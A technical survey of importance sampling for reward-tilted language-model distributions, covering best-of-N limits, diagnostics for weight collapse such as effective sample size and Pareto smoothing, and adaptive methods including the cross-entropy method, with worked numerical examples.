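The criteria can also agree. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a random disturbance pushes a system past a threshold, using a proposal centred on the most likely way for this to happen. As the noise level ε shrinks, the relative error of a single draw grows like ε^(−1/4), so the required sample size grows like ε^(−1/2). The KL analysis gives the same rate, with different constants and assumptions. With this proposal, reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 requires only about ten times as many samples, even though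 in one example the event's probability falls from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻²⁰².

### Yes-or-no rewards and best-of-N sampling

If a fraction μ of the base model's responses are correct, ρ is close to 1/μ under a strong tilt. The KL criterion gives the same number, because all correct responses have the same weight. A batch of 1/μ responses includes a correct one about 63% of the time, and a batch three times as large does so 95% of the time. Making the tilt even stronger does not increase the number of samples needed, because ρ cannot exceed one over the probability of the maximum reward for any β.

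Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit on how far it can move from the base model. If no two responses have the same reward, the best of N has weight N u^(N−1) relative to the base model, where u is the fraction of base responses that score lower. Averaging the log of this weight gives

KL(best-of-N ‖ p) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this expression as an upper bound, along with bounds for other divergences. One of those bounds implies that ρ is at most N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. Since exp(KL) is about N/e, the two criteria nearly agree, and both are close to N, the number of samples that best-of-N draws. The best-of-N weights never exceed N, so no extremely large weights inflate ρ.

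With 3,000 draws from the normal rewards, best-of-N reaches a KL divergence of 7.0 nats and an average reward of about 3.55. This is close to the highest possible average reward at that divergence, 3.74, which the tilted distribution achieves.

When a few responses are very probable, the formula overstates how far best-of-N moves from the base model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bounds the divergence by the average of log[(1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε], where ε is the base probability of the chosen response. If the best response has a base probability of one half, the bound approaches log 2 as N grows, while log N − 1 keeps increasing.

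### When more samples make the answer worse

For a fixed tilt, more samples bring the result closer to π. In best-of-N, however, a larger N also selects more strongly for reward, which makes reward hacking more likely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off by comparing best-of-N with some better distribution π*. It measures how well the base model p covers π* by the average of π*/p under π*. This coverage coefficient C is ρ with π* as the target.

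Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's responses, and let R be the maximum reward. Up to constant factors, best-of-N falls short of π* in true reward by at most

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks as the batch becomes more likely to include a good response. The second grows because a larger batch gives more chances to pick a bad response that the reward model overrates. Ignoring logarithms, the best N is proportional to (RC/ε)^(2/3), which makes the shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). The smallest shortfall that any method can guarantee is proportional to ε. Making the reward model a thousand times more accurate therefore reduces that minimum a thousandfold, but reduces best-of-N's guaranteed shortfall only about a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues prove that this weakness belongs to best-of-N itself and is not just the result of a loose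 bound.

Best-of-N does better when the maximum of π*/p is small, and not only its average. Its shortfall is also proportional to ε when N is a little above that maximum. For right-or-wrong answers, the average and the maximum are both 1/μ, which may explain why best-of-N did well in many of their experiments. On school maths problems, with 8,192 samples per problem, it raised a small model's accuracy by 13% with the strongest reward model and lowered it by 5.6% with the weakest.

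Sampling from the tilted distribution itself keeps the strength of the selection fixed, but it can take many draws. Huang and colleagues point out that rejection sampling, which accepts each draw with probability proportional to its weight, can need about e^(βR) draws. This is a worst case, and for a yes-or-no reward under a strong tilt it needs only about 1/μ.

Their alternative penalises the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. Above a cut-off, the resulting weights grow linearly with the reward, so the number of draws needed grows only in proportion to R divided by the penalty's strength. With the weakest reward model, this method raised accuracy by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error, whereas best-of-N lowered accuracy. With the strongest, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-N did. The method avoids the worst failures, but it samples from a different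 target, so it is no substitute when one needs averages under π.

### How far can one tilt a fixed set of samples?

The answer depends on how the base model's rewards are distributed near the top. Iyer, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits for Weighted Empirical Approximations of Tilted Distributions*, a paper published at a 2026 conference, let the tilt and the sample size grow together. For rewards with a finite maximum and a smooth enough tail below it, they find three outcomes:

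- If ρ/N goes to zero, the reweighted sample matches the tilted distribution.
- If ρ/N settles at a constant, the result remains random, because it depends on the few samples that happen to fall near the maximum.
- If ρ/N goes to infinity, the highest-reward sample takes over, so choosing a response by weight amounts to best-of-N sampling.

Under a strong tilt, the responses that matter have rewards within about 1/β of the maximum. If the base model produces them with probability proportional to β^(−α), then ρ grows like β^α. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1 and ρ is about β/2. At β = 20, ρ is then about 10, compared with a worst case of 121 million for the same range of rewards. With α = 5, doubling β multiplies ρ by 32. The KL criterion grows at the same rate in these cases, so it differs from ρ only by a constant factor.

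A finite maximum reward helps only if samples are likely to get near it. If the reward is the number of heads in 100 fair coin flips, its maximum is 100, but ρ still grows with β toward 2¹⁰⁰. For unbounded rewards with normal-like tails, Iyer and colleagues find that ρ grows exponentially in a power of β, which is β² in the normal case.

They also state informally that the three outcomes carry over to these unbounded rewards. This seems to conflict with Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem. For normal rewards with s = 1 and large β, a batch of exp(0.75β²) samples is far smaller than ρ = exp(β²), but it should be enough because it is far larger than exp(KL) = exp(β²/2). The highest reward in the batch is about 1.22β, above the target's mean of β. The required number of samples still grows exponentially, but the exponent appears to be half as large as their statement implies.

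When rewards are exponentially distributed, ρ can be infinite even though exp(KL) is small. If the mean reward is 1, the tilted distribution exists for any β below 1, but ρ is infinite once β reaches 0.5. At β = 0.6, exp(KL) is only 1.8. The estimate of Z still converges at this β, but its typical error shrinks like N^(−0.4) instead of the usual N^(−0.5).

A cleverer way of reweighting the same samples would not help much, at least in large batches. Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* that, for a fixed tilt and bounded data, no estimator has a better worst-case chance of a small error than the usual reweighting as N grows. Their error bounds shrink with N, but the constants can grow exponentially with the tilt. The optimality result applies when samples are the only information about the base distribution. With a language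 model, one can also compute p(y) for any response, and so can draw from a better proposal or, as Sanz-Alonso suggests, reach a distant target in stages.

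## How can one tell that the weights have collapsed?

Very unequal weights are easy to recognise, but a batch can also fail when its weights look normal. The responses with the largest weights are those that the proposal draws far less often than the target does, so they are the most likely to be missing from the batch. Suppose a set A of responses has probability π(A) under the target and q(A) under the proposal. A batch of N draws misses all of A with probability (1 − q(A))^N, which is close to 1 when q(A) is far below 1/N. Up to a constant factor, the weights in such a batch are the same as if π(A) were zero. They may be nearly equal, and they give no information about the size of π(A).

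### The estimated variance

A common way to check a Monte Carlo average is to estimate its variance from the same draws and stop sampling once that variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is unsound for the plain estimator. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This sample size depends only on ε and is the same for every proposal, every target and every f whose root mean square under the target is at most 1. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate has no such limit, so on a hard enough problem the test can be passed while the estimate is still wrong. Their bound on the sample size at which the test is passed is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, so the theorem establishes the flaw only in principle.

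Their coin-flip demonstration is closer to practice. The proposal flips a fair coin 100 times, the target has 70% heads, and f = 1, so the right answer is 1. As they raised the number of samples from one to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small regardless of the actual error.

About 41% of batches of 1,000 sequences contain none with more than 65 heads, even though such sequences have 84% of the target probability. In those batches the estimate averages 0.16, with an estimated standard error of about 0.06, so the true value is more than a dozen standard errors away.

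The error is obvious here because the right answer is 1, but for a tilted language model nobody knows Z. Chatterjee and Diaconis have no proof that variance estimates are equally unreliable for the self-normalised estimator, but these estimates can also fail. In the same batches, the self-normalised estimate of the probability of more than 65 heads is exactly zero, with a standard error of zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect an estimated KL divergence to have similar problems, since it also comes from importance sampling.

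### The share of the largest weight

They instead divide the largest weight in a batch by the sum of all the weights, and average this share over many independent batches of the same size. If the average is below a threshold such as 0.01, they take N to be large enough. Z cancels, and the average is easy to estimate because each share lies between 0 and 1. The drawback is that the method requires extra batches. In the coin example, they used 500 for each sample size.

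The measure works when the log-weights are concentrated under the target. If N is too small, most of the target's probability belongs to responses with larger weights than any in the batch. The rest belongs mostly to responses with weights just below the largest in the batch, so the sum of the weights is only a few times that largest weight. In the coin batches where no sequence has more than 65 heads, a sequence with 65 heads has a weight of 54 and the weights add up to about 163 on average, so one such sequence has about a third of the total.

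Chatterjee and Diaconis also tested the measure on Donald Knuth's problem of random paths that never cross themselves on a 10 × 10 grid. The average share was above 0.2 with 1,000 samples, began to fall noticeably around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000.

They prove that when the estimate is accurate, the largest weight must be a small share of the total, although the bound is too loose to use in practice. The converse is false. Their counterexample is equivalent to the earlier case in which one response in a million is correct and correct responses make up half of the tilted distribution. Of all batches of 1,000, 99.9% contain only incorrect responses, which all have the same weight. The largest weight's average share is therefore about 0.002, well below the threshold, even though nearly every batch misses half of the tilted distribution. With language models, any right-or-wrong reward on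 a hard problem has the same structure.

### What the effective sample size leaves out

Ideally, the ESS would be the number of draws from the target that give the same mean squared error as the N weighted samples. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs how the usual formula follows from this definition. The derivation ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimator and assumes that all samples come independently from one proposal. It sets Z to 1 and later drops that assumption. It also uses two Taylor approximations, the second of which removes f from the result.

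That second step drops the covariance, under the target, between the weight and the squared distance of f from its average. *Stable Asynchrony*, which uses ESS to monitor reinforcement learning, gives weak correlation between the weights and the averaged quantities as one condition the formula needs. A reward tilt breaks this condition when the averaged quantity is the reward itself. With normal rewards and s = 1, the variance of the estimated average reward in a large batch is 1 + β² times what the ESS implies, or 17 times at β = 4. Elvira and colleagues simulated the same situation with two normal distributions whose means differ. The formula was too optimistic in every case, and its error grew as the means moved apart.

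The formula can also be too pessimistic. If the proposal is a normal distribution twice as wide as the target, a large batch has an ESS of 66% of N. For estimating the target's mean, however, it is worth 116% of N, because the proposal draws more often from the tails, which contribute most to the error. So a low ESS does not prove failure, but Elvira and Martino still regard it as a symptom of malfunction, and in language-model work it has been a useful warning:

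- *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked token ratios during training. In one model, the error of the importance-weighted method stayed at its floor until the ESS fell below half the batch, and by step 30 it was 152 times as large.
- *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) used weights based on reward ranks on 3,973 school maths problems. At N = 1 every problem counted equally, but by N = 256 the ESS had dropped to about 25. Doubling N once more left it near 10, with no weight at all on 99.5% of the problems, so the main results stop at N = 256.

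A high ESS is much weaker evidence. The coin batches described above have an ESS of about 7 out of 1,000, which is low enough to cause concern, but N/ρ is only 0.0004. The formula never gives less than 1, so it can't show how bad the collapse is. Elvira and colleagues call its failure to detect infinite variance a major defect. The formula also uses only the weights, not the samples themselves. Many algorithms resample, which means copying samples with large weights and discarding those with small ones. Afterwards all the weights are equal and the ESS is N, even if the batch consists of N copies of one response.

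*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) measures how misleading a high ESS can be. The target was a mixture of eight well-separated normal distributions in 16 dimensions, and the proposal matched one of them exactly. The ESS was between 97.9% and 99.6% of N, although the proposal missed 87% of the target's probability. Trained neural samplers that covered two of the eight distributions had an ESS of 91% to 97% of N while missing 78% to 87% of the probability. A language model fine-tuned to produce one kind of high-reward answer could also have a high ESS while missing most of the target's probability.

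Other summaries of the weights have the same limitation. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, show that ESS measures how far the normalised weights are from equal weights in Euclidean distance, and they derive alternatives from other distances. Suppose one of 1,000 samples has half the weight and the others share the rest equally. The ESS is 4, the reciprocal of the largest weight is 2, and the perplexity (the exponential of the weights' entropy) is 63. All three measures equal the number of samples when the weights are equal, whatever the batch has missed.

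### Fitting the tail of the weights

One can also use the largest observed weights to judge how much larger the unseen ones might be. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 3√N weights, or to the largest fifth if that is fewer, so for 10,000 samples they use the top 300. The fitted shape parameter k describes how slowly the tail falls off. When k is positive, the chance that a weight exceeds x shrinks roughly like x^(−1/k), so the variance is finite only if k is below 0.5, and the mean only if k is below 1.

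For the exponentially distributed rewards in the previous section, k can be calculated exactly. With a mean reward of 1, the chance that exp(β r) exceeds x is x^(−1/β), so k equals β. This is why the variance became infinite at β = 0.5 and the error shrank more slowly beyond that point, as N^(k−1).

The method then replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, none of them above the largest observed weight. This lowers the variance but adds some bias. Vehtari and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a reliable smoothed estimate needs about 10^(1/(1−k)) samples, which is 100 for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for k = 0.7, and ten billion for k = 0.9. Equivalently, with N samples, k should be below 1 − 1/log₁₀N, which is 0.67 for 1,000 samples. They also advise against trusting the error estimate when k is above 0.7, however large the batch, because bias then dominates.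 Even at k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples, instead of the usual four times.

The true k is always below 1, since the weights have a finite mean, and it is negative if they have an upper limit. The estimate is useful because it can still be large. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed proposal for a normal target, with bounded weights. By 128 dimensions, all but a few of the weights were practically zero. At 1,024 dimensions, the upper limit was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight in the batch. The estimated k rose past 0.7 as the dimension grew, correctly indicating that the bound did not help in practice. Normal rewards at β = 4 should likewise give an estimate well above 0.7 in a batch of 3,000, although all moments of the weights are finite.

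The weights can still be poor when k is just under 0.7, though. In *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026) studied algorithms that move samples to the target through a series of intermediate distributions. They found that k = 0.7 typically goes with a small ESS. In one test, they resampled and moved the samples only when k exceeded 0.7. This cut the average number of such steps from 115 to fewer than four but made the errors about 7 to 22 times as large.

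Estimating k does not require an accurate importance-sampling estimate, so it avoids the objection that Chatterjee and Diaconis raised against variance estimates. But the fit can only extend a tail that has begun to appear in the batch. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge the counterexample with one rare, heavy point, but report seeing such behaviour in their applications only with very small samples. Those applications are mostly statistical models with continuous parameters, so this is little reassurance for right-or-wrong rewards.

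### Counting distinct proposals

Some adaptive methods use several proposals at once, and these can all end up in the same place. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, tested this on a two-dimensional target with five modes (peaks), drawing 500 samples from each of five proposals. The ESS was 79% of the total sample count with one proposal on each mode, and still 73% with all five on the same mode. One over the largest share of the total weight even improved, from 20% of the sample count to 54%.

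Their effective number of proposals is

1 / (v₁² R₁ + v₂² R₂ + …),

where vₙ is the nth proposal's share of the total weight and Rₙ measures its overlap with the others. To find Rₙ, they take each of the proposal's samples and divide all the weight near it by the nearby weight from the same proposal, then average these ratios. With five equal shares and no overlap, every R is 1 and the count is 1/(5 × 0.04) = 5. If the five proposals coincide, every R is 5 and the count is 1. The measured values were 5.00 and 1.00, and six proposals in two groups of three gave 2.00.

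This count detects duplicated proposals but not missing modes. Five proposals on five modes of a ten-mode target would still score 5, and a single proposal always scores 1. The count also depends on how one measures similarity between samples. Distance works in two dimensions, but text would need another measure, such as a comparison of meaning.

### Checks for a language-model user

The check that takes the least computation is to split the samples into several independent batches and compare their estimates of Z and of the quantity of interest. Large disagreements reveal a failure, but agreement is less informative. In the one-in-a-million example, ten batches of 1,000 have a 99% chance of agreeing perfectly on the wrong answer. An estimate of Z that keeps rising as N grows also suggests that important responses are still missing, although in the same example the estimate would usually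 stay flat for hundreds of thousands of draws.

ESS, the largest share and k take almost no compute once the weights exist, and any one of them can reveal a problem that the others understate. None of them can detect a group of responses that was never sampled. With a right-or-wrong reward, the number of correct responses is more informative. If none of 1,000 sampled responses is correct, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, with β = 13.8, correct responses would make up more than 99.9% of the tilted distribution.

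Responses from another source, such as people or a different model, can be used to check the batch's estimate of Z without relying on the proposal. Z is a sum of positive terms, so the sum of p(y) exp(β r(y)) over any set of distinct responses is a lower bound on Z. If this bound is above the batch's estimate, the estimate is too low. In the four-response example, a typical batch without D estimates Z at 2.8, but the four products add up to 3.7. The check rarely helps for long responses, because each has such a small probability that even thousands may account for almost none of Z.

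If the behaviour is common enough, one can check the importance-sampling estimate against plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) did this for the probability of harmful responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. For most prompts, the estimate from 1,000 importance samples agreed closely with the estimate from 10,000 plain samples. This check can't confirm estimates for much rarer behaviour, because 10,000 plain samples have a 1% chance of including an event with a probability of one in a million.

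## How does adaptive importance sampling improve a proposal?

Adaptive importance sampling uses each weighted batch of samples to choose a better proposal for the next batch. Even a batch too small to give useful estimates under π can show which way to move the proposal, and a few such moves can replace millions of samples. But each new proposal must come from a fixed family of distributions, so the method works only if that family contains a distribution close to π.

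### Draw, weight, refit, repeat

Elvira and Martino fit most of the existing algorithms into one loop:

1. Draw a batch of samples from the current proposal q.
2. Give each sample its weight, w̃(y) = p(y) exp(β r(y)) / q(y).
3. Use the weighted samples to choose a new q from the family, and go back to step 1.

The loop ends after a set number of rounds or once the ESS is high enough. The final estimate can use only the last batch or every batch.

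Step 3 needs a criterion for what makes a proposal good. The usual choice is KL(π ‖ q), whose exponential is roughly the number of samples that importance sampling needs. Let q_θ be the member of the family with parameters θ. Then

KL(π ‖ q_θ) = (average of log π(y) under π) − (average of log q_θ(y) under π).

Only the second average depends on θ, so the best proposal is the one that gives samples from π the highest average log-probability. Nobody can draw those samples, but the weighted batch provides an estimate of the average. The refit therefore maximises

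Σ w̃(yᵢ) log q_θ(yᵢ).

This is ordinary maximum likelihood, except that each sample counts w̃ times. The unknown Z again makes no difference.

For an exponential family, the answer is a formula. The members of such a family have the form

q_θ(y) = g(y) exp(θ · t(y) − A(θ)),

where t(y) is a list of statistics, g is a fixed function, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add to one. Normal distributions and coin flips both fit this form. The average log-probability under π is then θ · (average of t under π) − A(θ), plus a constant. The derivative of A is the average of t under q_θ, so setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

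(average of t under q_θ) = (average of t under π).

Because A is convex, the divergence is smallest at this point. The best proposal has the same moments as the target, and Σ w̃ t / Σ w̃ estimates those moments. For a normal proposal, this means using the weighted mean and variance of the batch, and for a coin flip, the weighted fraction of heads. Control engineers also use the weighted-mean update, under the name path-integral control.

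*The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) gives these simple formulas as the main reason to minimise the KL divergence rather than the variance, since minimising the variance generally takes numerical optimisation. This choice seems to sacrifice little. *Adaptive Importance Sampling in General Mixture Classes* (Cappé, Douc and colleagues, 2007) reports that in many examples the KL divergence, the ESS and the variance of typical estimates improved together.

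In the earlier example of 100 coin flips, the loop can get close to the target in two refits. With a fair coin as the proposal, many batches of 1,000 sequences miss most of the 70%-heads target, but the weighted fraction of heads in such a batch is still about 63%. Refitting the coin to 63% heads lowers ρ from 2.8 million to 8, so the next 1,000 draws are about as informative as 125 draws from the target. The second refit uses these draws to bring the heads probability within about one percentage point of 70%, which raises the ESS above 90% of N.

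The first batch was useless as an estimate and still produced a good proposal, because the refit had only one number to find.

### How the methods developed

Early versions used few rounds and simple families of proposals. *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling* (Delyon and Portier, 2018) traces the idea to Kloek and van Dijk, who in 1978 used a two-stage procedure to choose a proposal from a parametric family. In the same year, Peter Lepage published VEGAS, an algorithm for integrals in particle physics. It divides each axis into bins, narrows the bins where the integrand is large, and draws each coordinate independently. VEGAS can follow a complicated shape along each axis, but it does poorly when a peak runs diagonally across several axes. In 1992, Oh and Berger extended the two-stage procedure to many stages, refitting the proposal each time with the samples from all earlier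 stages.

Population Monte Carlo, which Cappé and colleagues introduced in 2004, replaces the single proposal with many local ones. In each round, the algorithm randomly perturbs every sample in the population, weights the perturbed samples, and resamples according to the weights. The next round starts from the resampled points. The population can adapt to a target with several peaks without anyone specifying where they are. Luengo, Martino and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation*, call the original algorithm numerically unstable and poor in many applications, but they credit it with reviving interest in the field.

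One improvement was to give the algorithm several kinds of nudge, such as small and large ones, and adapt how often it uses each. *Convergence of adaptive mixtures of importance sampling schemes* (2007) proves that these updates never increase the KL divergence if they use exact averages instead of estimates. But the kinds of nudge stayed fixed.

Cappé and colleagues removed that restriction in the mixture version. Their proposal is a weighted sum of components, such as normal distributions, and each round adjusts every component's share, mean and covariance. Because a sample might have come from any component, the algorithm splits the sample's weight among them. If a component accounts for 30% of the proposal's density at some point, it gets 30% of the weight of a sample there. Its new share is the total weight it receives, and its new mean and covariance are averages over all the samples,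 weighted by how much it received from each. Cappé and colleagues track progress by dividing the perplexity of the weights by N, which estimates exp(−KL(π ‖ q)).

They tested this on a target with two distant peaks in ten dimensions. The starting proposal, one broad normal distribution, had an ESS of 0.015% of N, so a batch of 5,000 samples was worth less than one draw from the target. After 20 rounds of 5,000 samples, 81 of 100 runs had reached a good proposal. In most of these, the proposal was effectively a single normal distribution stretched over both peaks, with an ESS of 27% of N. The last round alone was then worth about 1,350 draws from the target, whereas all 100,000 samples from the starting proposal would have been worth 15. When credit for each sample went entirely to the component that had generated it, instead of being divided among the components, only 45 runs succeeded.

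The mixture version refits on the latest batch and ignores the earlier ones. Cornuet, Marin and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, keep every sample. Simply merging the batches would be risky, because an early round with a poor proposal can contribute a few huge weights that swamp the later rounds. They therefore recompute all the weights after each round, as if every sample had come from the average of the proposals so far:

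w̃(y) = p(y) exp(β r(y)) / [(N₁q₁(y) + … + N_J q_J(y)) / (N₁ + … + N_J)],

where N_j is the number of samples in round j. In the four-response example, response D has a normalised weight of 270 when it comes from the base model. If a second round of the same size gives all four responses probability 0.25, the average proposal gives D a probability of 0.1255, and its weight drops to 2.2.

Elvira and Martino note that, for a fixed set of proposals, these weights never increase the variance of the plain estimator. However, they require computing every sample's probability under every proposal, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of rounds. This extra work matters little when evaluating the target takes most of the computing time. In a population-genetics problem with a slow-to-compute likelihood, Cornuet and colleagues got results similar to those of Markov chain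 Monte Carlo, a standard alternative, in about 20 minutes instead of two hours.

They also compared the recomputed weights with ordinary ones on a banana-shaped target, using the same number of samples and the same kind of refit. In 20 dimensions, the mean squared error for the first coordinate's mean was 0.008 with the recomputed weights and 0.032 with the ordinary ones. In five dimensions, the two errors were nearly equal. Both figures are averages over only ten runs and vary a lot.

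The usual convergence proofs do not apply to this method because later proposals depend on earlier samples. *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2012) addresses this problem. *Enhanced convergence rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with recycling schemes* (2025) combines recycled samples with quasi-Monte Carlo points, which cover the space more evenly than random draws.

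### The cross-entropy method

All of these refits need at least a few samples with useful weights. With a right-or-wrong reward, a batch with no correct responses is useless for refitting. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events, avoids this problem by starting with an easier target.

Suppose the goal is the probability that r(y) is at least γ when y comes from p. The best proposal would be p restricted to the responses that reach γ. de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, approach it as follows:

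1. Start with the base distribution p as the proposal.
2. Draw N samples and rank them by reward. Set the threshold at the reward that the top 10% reach, or at γ if that is lower.
3. Keep only the samples that reach the threshold, called the elite samples. Weight each by p(y)/q(y), where q is the proposal that produced it, and refit the proposal to them.
4. If the threshold is still below γ, return to step 2 with the new proposal.
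5. Once the threshold reaches γ, draw a larger batch from the final proposal and estimate the probability by importance sampling.

The elite fraction is usually between 1% and 10%, so each refit has a reasonable number of samples, however rare the final event is. The new proposal makes high rewards more common, so the threshold for its top 10% of samples is higher.

Their first example is a small network with five links whose lengths are random and exponentially distributed. The goal is to estimate the probability that the shortest route across the network is at least 2. Each round used 1,000 samples and an elite fraction of 10%. The table's link columns give the proposal's mean lengths after each refit.

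| Round | Threshold | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The refits made links 1 and 2 several times longer and hardly changed link 3, using only the route lengths as information about the layout. A final batch of 100,000 samples gave an estimated probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million samples for the same precision.

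A version of the method for optimisation searches for the sample with the highest reward. It omits the weights in step 3 and refits the proposal to the unweighted elite samples. In one test, the reward was the number of bits that matched a hidden ten-bit string. With 50 samples per round, the proposal converged to the correct string in three rounds.

Leaving out the weights changes the distribution the procedure converges to. Suppose the rewards are initially standard normal, and each round refits a normal distribution to the unweighted top 10%. Even with unlimited samples, every refit shrinks the standard deviation to 41% of its previous value, and the proposal concentrates at a single point near 3.0. Tilting would keep the standard deviation at 1. The weights p/q tie the result to the base model, so estimating averages under π requires them.

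Kroese and colleagues state the method with any positive function H(y) in place of the yes-or-no condition. When H(y) = exp(β r(y)), the ideal proposal is π, and the refit is the weighted maximum likelihood fit derived above.

They also show that the method can be inaccurate in high dimensions. In one test, the base distribution flips 80 coins that each land heads 10% of the time, and the event is at least 48 heads. The true probability is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. After five rounds of 10,000 samples, a typical final estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with an estimated relative error of 30%, which was far too low. The best proposal gives every coin a 60% chance of heads, but the method fitted 80 separate probabilities, and the noise in each one made the proposal worse. Fitting the same probabilities to samples drawn from the target by Markov chain Monte Carlo gave an estimate of 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸. They found that the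 gap between the two approaches widens as the number of dimensions grows. Larger batches improve the standard method, but in high dimensions they may have to be impractically large.

### Tilting in stages

For a reward tilt, increasing β a little at a time plays the same role as the rising threshold. The benefit is easiest to calculate for the normal rewards used earlier, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, if we treat each response as just its reward. Tilting only shifts the mean, so we use the family of all normal distributions with standard deviation s as proposals.

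As before, a single jump to the full tilt has a KL divergence of β²s²/2 and a ρ of exp(β²s²). *Adaptive Methods for Sequential Importance Sampling with Application to State Space Models* (Cornebise, Moulines and Olsson, 2008) uses this kind of shift to show why increasing the sample size is often not enough.

Adaptive importance sampling can divide the tilt into k equal steps and refit the proposal after each one. Each round then has to cover only βs/k standard deviations. Its KL divergence is β²s²/(2k²), so by the KL rule it needs about exp(β²s²/(2k²)) samples, and its ρ is exp(β²s²/k²). For β = 4 and s = 1, the KL rule gives 3,000 samples for the single jump and 1.6 for each of four steps. One or two samples are too few to refit a proposal, so the table instead uses a target ESS of 1,000 in every round.

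| Steps | Tilt per step | ESS as a share of N | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 8.9 million | 8.9 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8% | 109,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 37% | 10,900 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 64% | 9,400 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 94% | 17,000 |

The total number of draws is lowest when k is about 1.4βs. With that many steps, the total grows in proportion to βs instead of exponentially in (βs)².

Adaptive importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws a new batch between steps. If we kept the original batch and multiplied its weights by exp(r) four times, the final weights would be exp(4r), the same as in the single jump. When we refit the proposal and draw a new batch each time, each round starts with nearly equal weights, and the sample sizes needed for the rounds add up instead of multiplying.

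Errors in one round do not carry over to the next. Suppose the first refit puts the mean at 1.07 instead of 1. The second round still targets a mean of 2, and its weights use the proposal that produced the samples, so the error only shortens the second step from 1 to 0.93.

The steps can differ in size, and we can choose each one as we go. Once we have a batch's rewards and probabilities, we can compute its ESS for any β without drawing new samples. We can therefore raise β until the ESS drops to, say, half of N, then refit the proposal and draw again. In the normal example, each step would be about 0.83, and five rounds would reach β = 4.

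Aiming at the final target from the start can also work, as it did for the coin with one adjustable probability. Delyon and Portier did this for a normal target in up to 16 dimensions, starting from a broad proposal centred far from it. They split 100,000 draws into 5, 20 or 50 rounds, and the error fell faster with more rounds.

Stages become important when the proposal has many parameters to fit. Suppose the 100-flip proposal had a separate heads probability for each flip. The first batch of 1,000, weighted for the 70% target, has an ESS of about 7. Each of the 100 fitted probabilities would therefore be off by about 0.18, and the new proposal would be roughly as poor as the fair coin. If successive rounds instead target 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% heads, the first round has an ESS of about 370 and the errors shrink to about 0.026. By the same arithmetic, the ESS stays around 200 or higher in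 the later rounds, and the final proposal has an ESS of roughly 60% of N.

This also helps explain why advice differs on how to divide the samples between rounds. Cornebise and colleagues suggest small batches at first, since a rough direction is enough to start, and Kroese and colleagues suggest about 1,000 samples per refit and 100,000 for the final estimate. Cornuet and colleagues insist on a large first batch, and used half of their samples on it in the banana test. Their method aims at the full target from the first round, so the first batch has to find the important regions by itself. With a rising threshold or tilt, the first target is close to the base model, so a small batch can be enough.

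### What the family has to contain

The arithmetic for k steps assumes that the family of proposals contains every intermediate target, or something very close to it. The normal example satisfies this assumption by design, but in cases that don't, adding steps may not improve the proposal at all.

Suppose the base model produces 20 pairs of fair coin flips, and the reward is the number of matching pairs. Under a strong tilt, nearly every pair matches, and ρ is close to 2²⁰, or about a million. The proposal draws all the flips independently, with an adjustable heads probability for each. Each flip is equally likely to be heads or tails under the target and every intermediate target, so matching the moments returns the fair coin in every round and ρ never improves.

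The proposal family only needs to let the second flip of a pair depend on the first. A single parameter, the probability that the two flips match, is then enough to represent every stage exactly, and the loop works as well as it does for normal rewards.

A language model's next-token probabilities can depend on all earlier tokens, and Blondel and colleagues proved that π always has an exact next-token form. So a flexible enough model could in principle represent every stage of the tilt. But more flexible models usually have more parameters, and de Boer and colleagues advise using several times as many samples as parameters. Smaller families of proposals need fewer samples but may leave out the dependence between tokens that the reward creates.

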